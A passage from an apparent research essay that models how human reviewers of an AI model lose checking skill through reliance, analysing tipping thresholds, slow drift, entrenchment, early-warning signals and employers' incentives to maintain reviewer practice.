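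Skill collapses to zero above the fold at *h* = 0.224. By then it has already fallen to 0.09 and the reviewed model errs in 55 per cent of outputs, so most of the damage happens gradually before the fold. In Krakauer's individual model, skill is still about 0.91 at the fold. The difference arises because Krakauer's model leaves out errors by the reviewed model. Here, as reviewers lose skill, those errors become more frequent until even weak reviewers see some of them, which slows the decline.

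The unstable state in the last column is the point where the tipping threshold crosses the line on which model error has adjusted to the current level of skill. After a sudden loss of skill, the model's errors have not yet multiplied, so the team is in more danger than the column suggests. Suppose a team with *h* = 0.2 has settled at a skill of 0.21 and then loses its best people. If skill drops to 0.10, it keeps falling for about a year and a half, to roughly 0.07, before the errors grow visible enough to reverse the decline. If skill drops straight to 0.07, it never recovers, although 0.07 is almost twice the skill at the unstable state.

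### Why faster correction lowers the threshold

In terms of *h*, the fold is at

h = √(α / (4β(1 + g)))

With the same α and β, this is 0.32 when *g* is 4, 0.22 when it is 9, 0.16 when it is 19 and 0.07 when it is 99. The more effectively training removes the errors reviewers catch, the lower the half-checking level must be for skill to survive.

Training removes the errors that keep reviewers practising. Caught errors can't exceed 1/(1 + g) of outputs, and at the fold they are half that maximum. If a company doubles its correction rate and its reviewers keep the same habits, they see about half as many errors, do less of the work themselves and lose skill. The table shows the result for a team with *h* = 0.1 as *k* rises with everything else fixed.

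| Correction ratio *g* | Skill | True error (%) | Caught errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 22 | 19.5 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 15 | 9.5 |
| 19 | 0.28 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 39 | 0.06 | 29 | 1.8 |
| above 49 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Faster correction lowers the true error rate at first, to a minimum of about 14 per cent when *g* is near 12. Beyond that, the loss of skill outweighs the gain from faster correction, and the model gets worse while reviewers catch fewer and fewer errors. If skill is fixed, a higher *g* always lowers the error rate.

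*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar result without skill decay. It shows that when people who label data with AI help are paid according to accuracy, their effort collapses as the AI becomes more accurate. It proposes tying pay to audits, which keeps effort above zero at a finite cost however accurate the AI is. A team could face skill decay and this loss of effort at once.

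The worked model also changes if reviewers must work through a random 5 per cent of cases without accepting the AI's answer, however few errors are visible. The usual response applies to the rest. Zero skill is then no longer a steady state, because reviewers always get some practice. With *h* = 0.2, the only steady state has a skill of 0.32 and a true error rate of 26 per cent, compared with 0.21 and 35 per cent without the rule.

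### A steady state that does not hold

The steady states depend on *g*, the ratio of the correction rate to the error inflow, but not on how fast the two processes run. If a company slowed both to a third of their former speed, for example by retraining less often on a product that also changes less often, every row of the first table would stay the same, though stability could change.

To test stability, take the Jacobian, which lists how each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. At any non-zero steady state, its four entries are

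- the effect of skill on skill growth: βr(1 − 2s)/(1 − s)
- the effect of model error on skill growth: 2βrs/e
- the effect of skill on error growth: −ke
- the effect of model error on error growth: −(u + ks)

A state is stable if the sum of the first and last entries is negative and the determinant (the first times the last, minus the second times the third) is positive. The determinant is positive exactly when s > 1/(2 + g), so the lower of the two non-zero states is always unstable. The upper state meets this condition, so its stability depends on the sum.

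If skill is above one half, the first entry is negative, so a small loss of skill corrects itself even if the model's error rate stays the same. The sum is then also negative, and the state is stable at any speed of retraining. In the example, this is true of the team with *h* = 0.1 and a skill of 0.64.

Below one half, the first entry is positive, so a small loss of skill would grow if model error stayed fixed. Only the rise in errors can bring reviewers back, and it has to come quickly enough. The condition is

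βr(1 − 2s)/(1 − s) < u + ks

At *h* = 0.2, the left side is 0.065. With *u* = 0.06 and *k* = 0.54, the right side is 0.172, so the steady state is stable. With *u* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.18, the right side is 0.057, so the steady state is unstable, though it still exists at the same skill of 0.21. The steady state becomes unstable when retraining is about 2.6 times slower than in the original example.

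The instability develops very slowly. A small disturbance sets off swings that last about ten years each and grow by some 60 per cent each time, and no review team will keep the same arrangements that long. The lag does more harm to a team that starts with high skill. Suppose reviewers with a skill of 0.8 adopt an *h* of 0.2 when the model errs in 12 per cent of outputs. With the original rates, skill declines to about 0.21 over three years and stays close to that level. With the slower rates, it falls to about 0.10 over the same period and then continues to zero. The error rate at three years is about 33 per cent in both cases. But the second team's skill faded while errors were still too rare to prompt much checking, and the team no longer catches enough of them to recover.

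Jolakoski and colleagues found endless cycles in their model of mental abilities, which come from a related loss of stability. Their analysis assumes that AI capability adjusts so fast that it is always at its steady value. The same assumption here would leave a single equation for skill, in which the upper state is always stable, so it would miss the effect of slow retraining.

"Faster correction" can mean two things with opposite effects. If training removes a larger share of the errors reviewers catch relative to the inflow, reviewers see fewer errors and the threshold falls. If errors enter and leave the model more quickly in the same proportion, the system responds sooner and is easier to keep stable.

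### How sharply reviewers respond to errors

The squares in the reliance formula are an assumption. Without them, reviewers respond more gradually:

1 − r = o / (o + h)

At half the half-checking level, they now work through a third of the cases instead of a fifth. The non-zero steady states have to satisfy α(1 − s) = βh(1 + gs), which has only one solution:

s = (1 − βh/α) / (1 + gβh/α)

This is positive only if βh is below α. In that case zero skill is unstable, and the team recovers from any skill above zero. If βh is above α, zero skill is the only steady state. The transition between these two cases is transcritical, as with the harvested fish stock, so skill declines smoothly and returns by the same path. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the condition always holds, because *h* can't be above 1. Skill is then 0.66 at *h* = 0.1, 0.47 at 0.2 and 0.23 at 0.5. In the Jacobian, the effect of skill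 on its own growth is now always negative, so slow retraining can no longer destabilise the skilled state.

The two formulas give almost the same skill at *h* = 0.1 (0.66 and 0.64), so a team that observed only its current state could not tell them apart. They diverge at higher values of *h*, where only one has a threshold.

Zero skill is technically stable for any power above 1, but this hardly matters when the power is just above 1. With a power of 1.2 and *h* = 0.2, the unstable state is at a skill of about two in a million. The fold is at *h* = 0.14 and a skill of 0.17 with a power of 3, and at *h* = 0.12 and a skill of 0.23 with a power of 4. So with a sharper response, skill collapses at a lower *h* and from a higher level. Krakauer's requirement that the temptation to use the tool be steep enough has the same origin.

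*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about a model in which AI answers private questions while people's shared knowledge erodes. In that model, shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional obligation can keep effort up and make collapse unlikely. A duty to work through certain cases regardless of the recent error rate would do the same for review teams.

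Visible errors may not lead people to rely less on AI. Meng argues that workers under pressure to meet output targets fix the AI's failures with more AI, which raises their dependence after every crisis. If reliance simply rose with caught errors, the equations here would have only one steady state, because reviewers who lost skill would notice fewer errors and so rely on the AI less. The rising dependence Meng describes requires output targets, which the worked model doesn't include.

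Averages can also make a threshold look sharper than it would be in a real team. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) finds an abrupt transition in its averaged equations but a smooth one when it simulates individual people, and its researchers expect overreliance to build gradually in practice. The paper holds the AI's quality fixed, but reviewers who share a model that learns from them also affect each other. Suppose half of a large team with *h* = 0.2 has lost all skill. The model makes more errors, so the other half sees more of them, works through 39 per cent of its cases and settles at a skill of 0.56. The team's average skill is then 0.28 and the true error rate is 28 per cent, both better than in a team where everyone's skill has fallen to 0.21. This assumes that each reviewer responds to the errors they catch themselves. If they respond to the team's average,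 the skilled half will be too relaxed.

### Errors that surface without reviewers

At zero skill, every output of the model is wrong and nobody notices. This is implausible for most products, because customers would complain. Suppose instead that a share *w* of errors comes to light regardless of reviewer skill, and that reviewers respond to all known errors, o = e(w + (1 − w)s), while training still uses only the errors they catch themselves.

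Zero skill is no longer a steady state, since outside reports prompt some checking. Steady states occur where o²(1 − s)/s equals *L*. If *w* is at least 1/(1 + g), known errors don't rise with skill, as the previous section showed. The expression then falls steadily from infinity at no skill to zero at full skill, so it equals *L* exactly once. With *g* = 9, there is only one steady state if *w* is above 10 per cent.

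That condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. The full calculation gives a limit nine times lower, because more than one steady state is possible only if

w < 1 / (9(1 + g))

The limit is 1.1 per cent for *g* = 9, or about 1.2 per cent if the independent reports also feed into training. So if customers or audits reveal just one error in fifty, and reviewers take those reports seriously, this model has no tipping threshold.

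Even when the model has only one steady state, that state can have low skill and a high error rate. With *w* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.3, skill settles at 0.04 and the true error rate at 73 per cent. With *w* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.2, skill settles at one third and the error rate at 25 per cent. Because there is no threshold, the team can recover by the same path, for example if it becomes more alert and *h* falls.

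The outcome also depends on whether the company uses the reports for training. With *w* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2, reviewers settle at a skill of 0.43 if the reports stay out of training, and the model errs in 20 per cent of outputs. If training uses all the reports, the error rate is slightly lower, at 18 per cent, but skill is only 0.29 because reviewers have fewer reasons to practise when the model is better.

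This result depends on reports reaching reviewers and changing what they do, so an incident log that only managers read would not help. Since outside reports are more likely to cover conspicuous failures, reviewers could stay alert to crashes while losing the ability to spot security holes that nobody has exploited.

### When reliance also means less checking

So far, reviewers have caught a share *s* of all errors, even in outputs they only skimmed. At the other extreme, they catch errors only in the cases they work through, so

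o = (1 − r)se

Training then learns only from those cases, and model error settles at 1/(1 + g(1 − r)s).

Reliance now feeds on itself directly, because reviewers who check less find less and so see less reason to check. This can happen while skill and model error stay the same. If 1 − r = o²/(o² + h²), as before, the share of cases they work through must satisfy

(1 − r)² − (1 − r) + (h/(se))² = 0

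or be zero. The equation has a real solution only if *se* is at least 2*h*. Reviewers with a skill of 0.8, working with a model that errs in 12 per cent of outputs, would catch errors in about 10 per cent if they checked everything. If *h* is above 5 per cent, they slide towards checking nothing, unless the model's errors multiply before the habit sets in. Their skill would be intact at first, so a manager could still reverse the slide by making them check again.

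When skill and model error also adjust, the threshold is much lower. With the example's values of α, β and *g*, a non-zero steady state exists only if *h* is below about 0.094, compared with 0.224 when reviewers catch errors in everything. The fold also occurs at a higher skill, about 0.48 instead of 0.09, so the team loses more skill in the collapse. The team with *h* = 0.1, which settled at a skill of 0.64 in the original model, has no skilled steady state. Real reviewers probably fall between the two versions, depending on how many errors they catch while skimming.

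## How stable oversight, slow drift and entrenchment differ

A two-year fall in caught errors is consistent with every outcome the worked model allows. The AI may have improved, the team may have declined to a worse level from which it can recover, or the team may be losing its skill permanently. Distinguishing these outcomes requires knowing which steady states exist, how fast the system moves towards them, and what happens when someone reverses the change that started the decline.

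### What each regime requires

The definition of stable oversight needs a limit on true error, because a system can also return reliably to a state with a high error rate. If the company accepts an error rate of up to 20 per cent and the correction ratio is 9, the steady error rate meets that limit only if skill is at least 0.44. In the worked model, this requires a half-checking level *h* below about 0.14. The steady state must also be stable, with a basin wide enough that the team returns to it after the setbacks it can expect, such as losing two experts in one summer.

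In slow undetected drift, true error rises while caught errors stay flat or fall. Since *o* = *s* × *e*, this happens whenever error rises and skill falls by at least the same factor. When *h* goes from 0.10 to 0.20, skill falls by a factor of 3.1 and error rises by a factor of 2.4, so reviewers catch about a quarter fewer errors. A team that meets this test may later stabilize or collapse.

Runaway entrenchment requires a loss that reinforces itself and outlasts its cause. The test is to return the changed parameter to its old value, wait several recovery times and see whether the bad state persists. It can persist only if the system has at least two stable states at that old value. The adoption model meets this test because people keep using AI until its benefit falls to about a third of the level at which they started. Bramson similarly argues that a system with only one possible long-run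 outcome isn't path dependent, however slowly it reaches that outcome.

The table places these tests in the worked model. Recovery time is the time in which a small disturbance shrinks by about two thirds.

| *h* | Skill at the skilled state | True error (%) | Skill at the unstable state | Recovery time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 15 | 0.006 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 35 | 0.037 | 19 |
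| 0.22 | 0.13 | 47 | 0.065 | 42 |
| above 0.224 | none | – | – | – |

When *h* is below 0.14, the team has stable oversight. Between 0.14 and the fold at 0.224, it still settles into a steady state, but at an error rate the company has said it won't accept. Above the fold, zero skill is the only stable state. Zero skill is also stable at every lower *h*, so a team can become entrenched in any of these ranges, but below the fold this happens only if a disturbance pushes it there.

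### Drift towards a steady state and drift past one

Suppose reviewers gradually get used to a good assistant, and *h* rises from 0.10 to 0.20 over several years. Skill and error follow the steady state as it moves, and they stop drifting if *h* stops rising. If *h* then goes back to 0.10, skill climbs from 0.21 to about 0.61 in ten months and true error falls from 35 to 18 per cent. Reviewers regain their skill before training has removed the errors, so caught errors jump from 7 to about 12.5 per cent of outputs before settling at 9.5. A manager who judges the recovery by rejections might well abandon it partway through.

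If *h* instead creeps past 0.224, no skilled steady state is left to follow. The system still moves slowly through the region where that state used to be, because the forces on it nearly cancel there. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) calls this the ghost of the vanished state. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, derives how long it lasts. Near a fold the dynamics reduce to dx/dt = d + x², where *d* is the distance past the fold. The time to cross from *x* = −1 to *x* = 1 is

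2 · arctan(1/√d) / √d

which is close to π/√d when *d* is small. It is 29 time units at *d* = 0.01 and 61 at a quarter of that distance.

The worked model behaves the same way. If a team has settled at *h* = 0.22, with a skill of 0.13, and *h* rises to 0.23, skill takes about 70 months to fall to 0.036. If *h* rises to 0.25 instead, roughly four times as far past the fold, the same loss takes about 35 months. People who accepted everything from the start would lose that much skill in about a year. The decline at 0.23 is so even that it looks just like drift with a moving steady state, although the team's circumstances haven't changed for years. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, call the sudden shift at the end of such a stretch long-transient tipping, and point out that the parameter change that caused it may have happened long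 before. An investigation that covers only the months before a review team's collapse could therefore miss the cause.

The slowness also leaves time to act. If the manager of the team at 0.23 brings *h* back to 0.20 after 60 months, the team recovers, even though it passed the fold long before. Bringing *h* back after 70 months is too late. Hastings and colleagues describe the same opportunity for coral reefs and for any system that overshoots a threshold only briefly compared with its own pace of change. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) finds that the last chance to turn back depends on both the fold and how fast the parameter is changing.

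The square-root rule holds only for a smooth curve. Kuehn shows that if the rate of change has a corner at its lowest point, the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/*d*. At *d* = 0.01, the delay is about 9 time units instead of 29. A company that switches between full and light checking by a fixed rule might create such a corner, and would then have much less time to notice.

The practical way to tell the two kinds of drift apart is to hold conditions fixed. A team following its steady state will then stop drifting, while a team past the fold will keep drifting. Near the fold this test takes a long time, because even a stable team needs 42 months to recover from a small disturbance at *h* = 0.22.

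### Entrenchment in people and in the model

Suppose a team at *h* = 0.25 has lost all its skill, and its manager persuades everyone to be as alert as they were at *h* = 0.20. Nothing improves, because people who catch no errors have nothing to be alert to. By the test above, the team is entrenched. But if the manager also makes everyone work through every case for one week, skill rises to about 0.045, which is enough to restart the loop. Within a year, skill is back above 0.2. The team had kept its habit of accepting answers, but its members could still learn.

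That easy rescue assumes that beginners learn from unaided work as fast as the worked model lets them. In the delegation model, practice helps in proportion to the skill a person already has, so someone with none gains nothing from working alone. *The enrichment paradox* falls between the two, with a small relearning term that it attributes to training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Raising that term from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time in its calculations from about 78 time units to 28. The test for entrenchment in people is therefore to take the assistant away for several months and measure detection. In the worked model, half the gap to full skill closes in three and a half months. A much slower recovery would suggest that the people who could have taught the others have left.

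Errors may also stay in the model after review has recovered. The test for this is to have skilled outside reviewers supply the training verdicts and to measure true error against an answer key not used in training. The worked model passes this test easily, whether or not training reinforces errors that reviewers approved, because each level of reviewer skill has a single steady error rate.

Errors persist longer under the training method that Rad and colleagues analysed, because its correction speed is proportional to e²(1 − e)², so the model learns little when nearly every answer is wrong. Even with perfect reviewers, reducing an error rate to 50 per cent takes eight times as long from 99 per cent as from 90 per cent. A model can also keep its errors if the developer has turned old approved outputs into reference answers, since the new verdicts then compete with the old ones. Neither mechanism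 alone creates a second stable state. But if correction takes longer than the company is willing to fund skilled review, the errors remain, as they would in a second stable state.

### Tipping by chance

Random fluctuations can push a system out of a stable state, and Hastings and colleagues give a rule for the average time before it escapes. The logarithm of that time is proportional to the height of the ridge between the two valleys divided by the square of the noise. Halving the noise therefore quadruples the logarithm, so a system that escapes after 10 time units on average would instead take about 10,000. The average skill of a team varies half as much when the team is four times as large (if its members' skills fluctuate independently), so small teams are far more exposed to chance than large ones.

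A single large shock can do the same. At *h* = 0.20, a team can recover from suddenly losing half its skill, but not if it loses half of what remains a year later. It could recover from either loss alone, but the second comes while the model's errors are still too rare to prompt much checking. Hastings and colleagues note the same effect in ecosystems when a new shock arrives before the system has recovered from the last.

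Some shocks can raise skill. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* with an AI capability of 0.9, final skill was 0.13 when the AI never failed and 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because outages force people to practise. Random shocks also leave the original steady state intact, so a favourable shock can reverse an unfavourable one. At *h* = 0.10, the skilled basin begins at a skill of 0.006, so hiring a few good reviewers might be enough to return the system to it.

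### Improvement that outruns the reviewers

In rate-driven tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, illustrate it with a system whose stable state and threshold move together at a constant speed *v*:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = v

The stable state lies at *x* = −λ − √μ and the threshold at −λ + √μ. As λ changes, the distance between them and the strength with which the stable state attracts stay the same, so a healthy stable state exists at every fixed value of λ. But if *v* is greater than μ, the system falls behind the moving stable state until the threshold overtakes it, and *x* runs away.

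Near the stable state, the lag is roughly the speed of change multiplied by the recovery time. In the worked model, the same speed of change therefore leaves a team at *h* = 0.20 about four times as far behind as one at 0.10. This linear estimate is only a rough guide. Ashwin and colleagues show that attraction weakens with distance from the stable state, so a system tips at a lower speed than the estimate implies.

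In the delegation model, rapid improvement in AI can tip a person into dependency even though the skilled state exists and remains stable throughout. Take someone with a skill of 0.6 who hands a fifth of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. They are heading for full skill. If the AI stays at 0.5 for 30 time units, their skill passes 0.95, their reliance falls almost to zero, and a later rise in the AI's skill to 0.9 no longer makes them dependent. But if the AI reaches 0.9 right away, the boundary between the two outcomes drops below a reliance of 0.05 at their level of skill, so their unchanged reliance of 0.2 now leads to dependency. *The enrichment paradox* holds AI capability fixed and lists this as a limitation, expecting that rising capability would probably hasten dependency.

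Model releases can have a similar effect in the worked model. Suppose a team has settled at *h* = 0.20, and a new version cuts true error from 35 to 5 per cent overnight, while new errors keep arriving at the usual rate. Reviewers see few errors and stop practising. Skill falls from 0.21 to about 0.08 over two years, then recovers because errors have become common again. If a second such release arrives a year after the first, skill falls to zero, but if the releases are several years apart, they do no lasting damage.

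Random noise can tip a system even when conditions change slightly slower than the critical speed. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) estimates how likely this is. A company that keeps its releases just under a calculated safe pace would still be taking a risk.

### Early-warning signals and their false alarms

Recovery from disturbances slows near a fold. Each month then resembles the previous one more closely and disturbances accumulate, so autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past) and variance both rise. Jolakoski and colleagues find that the recovery rate in their model falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance to the fold, as theory predicts. They don't yet consider this slowing something to monitor, because their model has no random fluctuations and no differences between people.

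Earlier work supports Le Penru and colleagues' warning that slowing can mislead in both directions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review cases of slowing without tipping and of tipping without slowing. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) reports that tipping by chance shows no such signals, which makes sense because the stable state doesn't weaken beforehand. In rate-driven tipping the stable state doesn't weaken either, but autocorrelation and variance can still rise in a simple model as the rate of change nears its critical value. Hastings and colleagues add that both indicators can rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if outside disturbances become more persistent.

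*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured false-alarm rates in simulations. With an alarm sensitive enough to catch 90 per cent of approaching transitions, the rate was 49 per cent for variance and 55 per cent for a more elaborate statistical test. At those rates, if one review team in ten were approaching a fold, about five out of six variance alarms would be false.

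Studying only failures makes early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance often showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, since a run of bad luck that ends in collapse tends to look like a trend. A company that studied only the teams whose review had failed would overestimate the signals in the same way. It would also need the records of teams that showed the same pattern but whose review did not fail.

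Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested for slowing in honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Their colony models predict slowing because the healthy state shrinks to nothing as foragers die faster. In simulations, detecting the slowing took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the expected trends appeared but barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from the survivors. A falling average temperature did slightly better than the more sophisticated indicators, though its predictive value was also modest. Part of the problem is that temperature reflects a colony's strength only indirectly.

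Caught errors have the same weakness, as the worked model shows. According to Hastings and colleagues, a series can give a warning only if it responds strongly to the combination of variables that is slowing down. Once the model's errors have adjusted, *e* = 1 − *go*, so true error moves *g* times as far as caught errors, in the opposite direction. At *h* = 0.20, a swing of 0.05 in skill moves true error by about 5.5 percentage points and caught errors by 0.6. If the team reviews 1,000 outputs a month, sampling alone makes the monthly caught-error figure vary by about 0.8 points, enough to hide the 0.6-point change.

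Sampling also pushes variance in the wrong direction. The variance of a count of rare events falls as the events become rarer, and caught errors drop from 9.5 to 5.9 per cent of outputs between *h* = 0.10 and 0.22. The sampling part of the variance therefore shrinks by about a third as the team approaches the fold, where theory predicts a rise. Measuring skill directly would avoid both problems, but estimating a recovery time of 42 months would still take many years of steady conditions. If skill has already fallen to 0.13, that low level is a sufficient warning without an estimate of recovery time.

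### Four hard cases

A gradual decline that levels off usually means that the team has reached a new steady state, as when skill slides from 0.8 to 0.21 at *h* = 0.20. That state is stable, but its error rate exceeds the company's limit, so this is drift that has stopped, and lowering *h* reverses it. A ghost can also produce a plateau. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) describes chains of ghosts, which would make a system pause several times before reaching its final state. If a good reviewer leaves a settled team, average skill drops and then climbs back towards the old level, but near a ghost it doesn't climb back.

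A review team may also swing between laxity and alarm every few months. In the worked model, swings take years, about seven at *h* = 0.20, and nearly die out after one. The growing swings that come with slow retraining are longer still, and the cycles that Jolakoski and colleagues found take 31.5 years. So a quarterly swing probably has another cause, such as complaints that arrive weeks after the careless approvals that prompted them. Skill plays little part, because six weeks of accepting everything would reduce it by only about 13 per cent, and the following six weeks of alarm would restore some of that. If the swings don't grow and average error stays within the limit, this counts as stable oversight. The team is still vulnerable to badly timed shocks. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that a given shock tips only at certain points in their cycle, and a team that loses its best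 people while it is lax is more likely to tip than one that loses them while everyone is checking.

A collapse in reviewer skill that reverses after one incident is the hardest case to judge at the time. After a serious failure reaches the news, reviewers may check everything for a month and regain their skill. This doesn't prove that the team was never entrenched, since a large enough push can move a system out of any stable state. In the worked model, a week was enough. If skill stays high once alertness returns to its old everyday level, the team had two stable states and the incident moved it from one to the other. If skill sinks again over the following year or two, the low state is the only stable one under current conditions, and skill will stay low unless the company changes those conditions or another incident raises it for a while.

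When reviewer skill falls while the model keeps improving, the system does not meet the definition of drift, because true error is falling, but more errors can still reach customers. In the worked model with *h* = 0.10, raising the correction ratio from 9 to 12 brings true error to its minimum, but the errors that get past review rise from 5.3 to 7.0 per cent of outputs, because skill falls from 0.64 to 0.51. Past the minimum, improvement turns into slow drift with no visible break.

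If automatic checks do most of the correcting, the AI model can keep improving even when reviewers can do little. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, part of machine capability doesn't depend on people, so AI can grow while human ability rises or falls. Improvement in the AI therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are keeping their skill. The quantity to follow is the rate of missed errors, e(1 − s). If skill drops from 0.8 to 0.4, reviewers miss three times as large a share of errors, so the AI's error rate has to fall by more than two thirds before fewer errors reach customers.

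## Whether planning ahead prevents the loss of review skill

Reviewers in the worked model react only to errors they have just caught, and people in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* react only to recent results. An employer can look further ahead, which suggests an objection to both models. A company knows that reviewers lose skill without practice, and it values their skill because the AI will sometimes fail, so it pays for enough practice. If some skill still disappears, the company must have judged that it wasn't worth keeping.

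The company almost certainly knows about the general problem, which Bainbridge described in 1983, but it may not know whether its own reviewers are losing skill. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) point out that AI raises output at first wherever it is worth adopting, so output figures can't show whether reviewers are keeping their skill. Regulators can lack this information too. Gan and Gan recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

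Suppose, though, that a company measures skill accurately. It may still choose to let the skill go.

### Why better checkers lead to less practice

In the workshop paper *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) consider people who sometimes have AI and must otherwise do a task themselves. The best plan is either to use AI whenever possible or to avoid it even when it is available, depending on how often the task comes up, how quickly skill fades and how often people have access to AI.

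*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a firm whose AI outperforms its worker whenever the AI functions, so involving the worker lowers output today. The firm does it anyway so that someone skilled can take over when the AI fails, and because the chance to build skill attracts workers who could go elsewhere.

Gan and Gan's model is closer to review, because people in it also help while the automated checker works. The checker could be a tool that scans software changes for faults. The share of errors that people and checker detect together is

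Φ(√(0.25 + V + C) − 1.645)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *V* is the capability that staff maintain through practice and training, and *C* is the evidence the checker adds. The 0.25 represents what untrained people would notice, and 1.645 corresponds to false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work. Gan and Gan compare three checkers, whose *C* values are 2.25, 6.25 and 16. When a checker fails, *C* is zero.

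Extra evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. Raising *V* from 0.48 to 1.48 adds about 10 percentage points to detection alongside the weakest checker, but only 0.2 points alongside the strongest. When the checker is down, it adds 16 points. A better checker therefore reduces how much skill adds to detection on days when the checker is working, so an organisation that takes all its days into account invests less in skill.

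In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation bears the full harm from missed errors and knows it loses 15 per cent of its capability each period without renewal. The checker is down for a fifth of the time, in long spells. The table shows what each organisation has kept after the checker has worked for a long period, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice (%) | Human capability | Detection while it works (%) | Detection when it first fails (%) | Detection ten periods later (%) |
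|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100 | 5.12 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| Intermediate | 31 | 2.46 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| Strongest | 0 | 0.48 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 71.5 |

The organisation with the strongest checker acts correctly by its own standard. Over a long simulated history it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0 per cent. The organisation with the strongest checker does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3 per cent of errors and the other misses 23.0 per cent.

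Minimising average cost does not guarantee a detection floor. Suppose the organisation must always be able to detect half of all errors if the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, it already meets this floor, so there is no extra cost. With the strongest, the floor raises the cost by about 15 per cent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. This is still well below the 1.203 with the intermediate checker, so the organisation is better off with the strongest checker even when it must maintain the floor.

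The organisation can also accept more false alarms during an interruption. Allowing false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work rather than 5 per cent raises first-failure detection with the strongest checker from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, without extra training.

Training that starts when the checker fails comes too late for the first cases. Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs a capability of 1, loses 10 per cent of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly 1, its capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372. If the periods are months and training takes a year, it has to start with about 3.2 times the required capability. It can start with less if some training is already under way when the checker fails.

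All these numbers are illustrative, and the argument holds only if human and automated evidence substitute for each other. In the formula, they do whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent, and at lower rates they still do if the checker alone would catch at least half of the errors. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, in which case a better checker could justify more practice.

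This organisation doesn't tip. It starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between the strongest and weakest checker has shrunk from 53 points to 6. So planning ahead removes the trap here, and what remains is a small reserve that the organisation chose. But it can rebuild promptly only because it knows that the checker has failed. In the review loop, the failure is a slow rise in errors that nobody sees, so the company doesn't know to start rebuilding.

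### How far ahead the decision-maker looks

In Caosun and Aral's model, a decision-maker chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI. One of their examples, with *r* for reliance and time in years, is

output = (1 − r)s + (0.8 + 1.3s − r)r

ds/dt = 0.3(1 − r − s)

The 0.8 is a gain from AI that doesn't depend on skill, the 1.3*s* is a gain that grows with skill, and the −*r* inside the brackets makes heavy use less productive. Without AI, skill and output both settle at 1.

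A worker who plans over ten years and discounts the future by 10 per cent a year settles at a reliance of 0.14 and a skill of 0.86. Output ends up about 1 per cent below what it would have been without AI. The worker accepts this knowingly, because the early gains are worth more than the later loss. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss, and more information about skill decay wouldn't change it.

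A manager with a three-year horizon sets reliance at 0.26 for the same worker, whose skill falls to 0.75 and whose output ends up 6 per cent below the level without AI. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker's whole discounted future, judged over the worker's own horizon, is worse than if AI had never arrived. Workers who choose their own reliance can't fall into the trap, since they can always choose not to use AI. By the equations above, the manager with a three-year horizon leaves the worker slightly better off than without AI. The trap occurs when the manager's horizon is shorter than about two and a half years, and at a one-year horizon the worker loses about 4 per cent.

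Managers also tend to ignore the value of a worker's skill outside the job, such as in finding another job. If that value exceeds about 4 per cent of what the skill produces at work, the worker is in the trap even under the three-year manager. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how their workers' skills develop over several years, much as some pay schemes already defer rewards until results are known.

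Their most worrying claim is that even an optimal plan can split workers into two groups. When AI's usefulness depends little on expertise, people who start above a threshold reach full skill and people who start below it lose all their skill. In their example, the threshold is 1.67 on a scale where full skill is 5. But their equations give this value for someone who puts no weight on future skill. At their stated discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a person with no skill would have a discounted output of 25 by giving up the AI for good, compared with 15 by handing everything to it.

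A threshold can remain even when people plan ahead, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a fully skilled person produces 1 and the AI produces 0.7, whatever its user's skill. Skill builds and fades at 10 per cent a year, and the planner again discounts by 10 per cent. The best plan is then either to work alone or to hand everything to the AI. Working alone is better for someone who starts with full skill. Someone who starts with none is better off staying with the AI, because slowly building skill by working alone is worth only as much as a steady output of 0.5. The two plans are equally good at a starting skill of 0.40, or 0.61 if the planner has a three-year horizon.

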